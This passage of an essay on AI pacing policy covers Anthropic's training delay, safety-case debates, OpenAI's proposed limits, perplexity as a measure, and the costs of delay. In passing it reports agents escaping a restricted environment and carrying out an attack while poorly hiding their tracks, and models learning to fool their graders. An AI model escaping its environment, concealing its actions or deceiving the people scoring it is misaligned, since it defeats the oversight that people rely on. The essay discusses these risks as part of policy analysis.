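3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

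Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei says that slowing down would mean giving companies "adequate time" to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are safe, rather than halting training. This puts the burden of proof on developers but leaves the standard of proof open, because how much time is adequate depends on what evidence the outsiders need. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might not follow.

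By the end of November, Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the year that Amodei said would help, but it is a real sacrifice that Anthropic made without waiting for its rivals.

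### Doubts about waiting for a safety case

Some people who want a much slower pace oppose making each release depend on a safety case. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before with a certificate. One of Wasil's readers raised a similar concern in 2023.

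Westover also imagines a magic box that could perfectly predict whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company with this box would still face other dangers. Thieves could steal a model it had decided not to release, or the methods for making one. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop just before the point of danger, and stopping that late would leave little time to negotiate. Westover compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes might work less well than expected.

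Westover's longer-term aim is an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. As a stopgap, Westover would restrict AI research directly, for example by forbidding companies to use a model for AI research until it is six months old. An inspector could check a model's age much more easily than its motives. But such a rule would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, so justifying it would take a strong case that the whole field is moving too fast.

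### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as compatible with continuing to build smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

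*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". By that reasoning, a company might have to stop even if it had somehow verified its system's motives. In that respect, the head of OpenAI has asked for more than many campaigners whom critics accuse of setting the bar too high.

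The details of Altman and Brockman's proposal are much less demanding. They suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

For measuring progress towards a limit, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

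1 / (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that always gives the right token a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text, and that developers' other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence this produces. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

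Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Developers take this measurement after pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things such as solving problems and writing working code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

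Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could make models' motives harder to trust, because a model trained to get high scores may learn to fool whoever or whatever assigns them.

Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes the product in the formula zero and the perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. A less obvious method would be to have the model give the right token a millionth of its usual probability once in every 50 tokens. That would raise its perplexity by about 32 per cent and leave its other predictions unchanged. Auditors would need to inspect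 the training data and methods to catch such tricks.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities might jump. They still support the proposal because it would provide some time and give people a standard to improve. A number is also harder to fudge than a safety case.

Companies can use perplexity at most to determine when they have reached a checkpoint. It doesn't measure whether the safeguards there are adequate, so companies would still need a standard for judging them.

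### The case for putting the burden on restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They argued that drastic restrictions need strong evidence because they could do great harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on them.

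Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures that nobody can predict. Governments can strengthen computer security and public health, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. These measures are useful whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. They also expected organisations to give AI systems important work only after the systems had proved reliable in less important work.

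This is a serious position, because free societies normally expect a government to justify a prohibition and don't expect citizens to justify each new activity. Resilience also doesn't depend on judging an AI system's motives. But some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, and some of the evidence of safety that the Statement's signatories want, may be available only after somebody has built a superintelligence. Whichever side has the burden of proof may therefore be unable to meet it. Reliable work in minor jobs is also weak evidence about a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to take control.

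After the summer's incidents tested their view, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack with known methods for controlling agents, and they think extra money would do more good if companies spent it on control rather than alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work, and they describe these standards as a way to pace the frontier. They would deal with dangers one by one, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out on their own.

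They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. These concessions are important because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection from a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

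Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that misbehaviour would become obvious well before AI could do serious damage. They think this has held up, since the agents were bad at hiding their tracks. So far this is true of the known incidents, but a better-hidden one might not have been discovered. Early warnings also help only if companies and governments respond faster than the models improve, and they have little time to respond if Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months is roughly right.

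### What delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account, slowing it down could lead to many deaths. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the electrification of rural America, which lightened housework and helped people live longer.

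About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly six million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by about 0.37 points. People who put the chance at 10 per cent could easily think a well-used year would lower it by that much, but someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent could not.

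The calculation leaves out gains in wealth and comfort, as well as future generations. It also assumes that a delay stops all the benefits, but a ban on superintelligence would still allow doctors and scientists to use existing models and less powerful new ones.

### Less careful developers

Delay may also let a less careful developer move ahead. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer's system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or 2 per cent if the developer slowed down, while a careless rival's system would have a 20 per cent chance. Suppose too that whoever finishes first determines the outcome. Slowing down then lowers the risk from 5 to 2 per cent if the careful developer still finishes first, but raises it to 20 per cent if the rival overtakes it.

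| | Chance the careless developer finishes first | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10% | 6.5% |
| Only the careful developer slows down | 40% | 9.2% |
| Both slow down equally | 10% | 3.8% |

If the careful developer slows down alone, its own system becomes safer but the world becomes more dangerous. Slowing down alone would help only if the careless developer had less than a 25 per cent chance of finishing first.

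This objection is strong against a pause by one company but much weaker against a rule that binds every company. OpenAI made the same point in November, saying it wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. In September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The objection also makes it easy for every company to regard itself as the careful one. If all developers are about equally careless, racing does not improve safety.

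For countries, the main worry about slowing down is China. Westover accepts that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first, but thinks the United States has a lead of several months. The lead may effectively be larger, because Chinese developers benefit from American progress and would lose some of that help if American companies slowed down. If an international ban failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese development to gain more time, which would clearly risk conflict.

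A worldwide ban would avoid the race if governments could enforce it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever doubted that governments could. They thought stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail, because it was getting cheaper to build every year and more people were trying. Altman has since called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. His earlier objection still applies to a ban without an end date, because if superintelligence keeps getting cheaper to build, inspectors will have to watch more and smaller projects the longer scientists take to agree.
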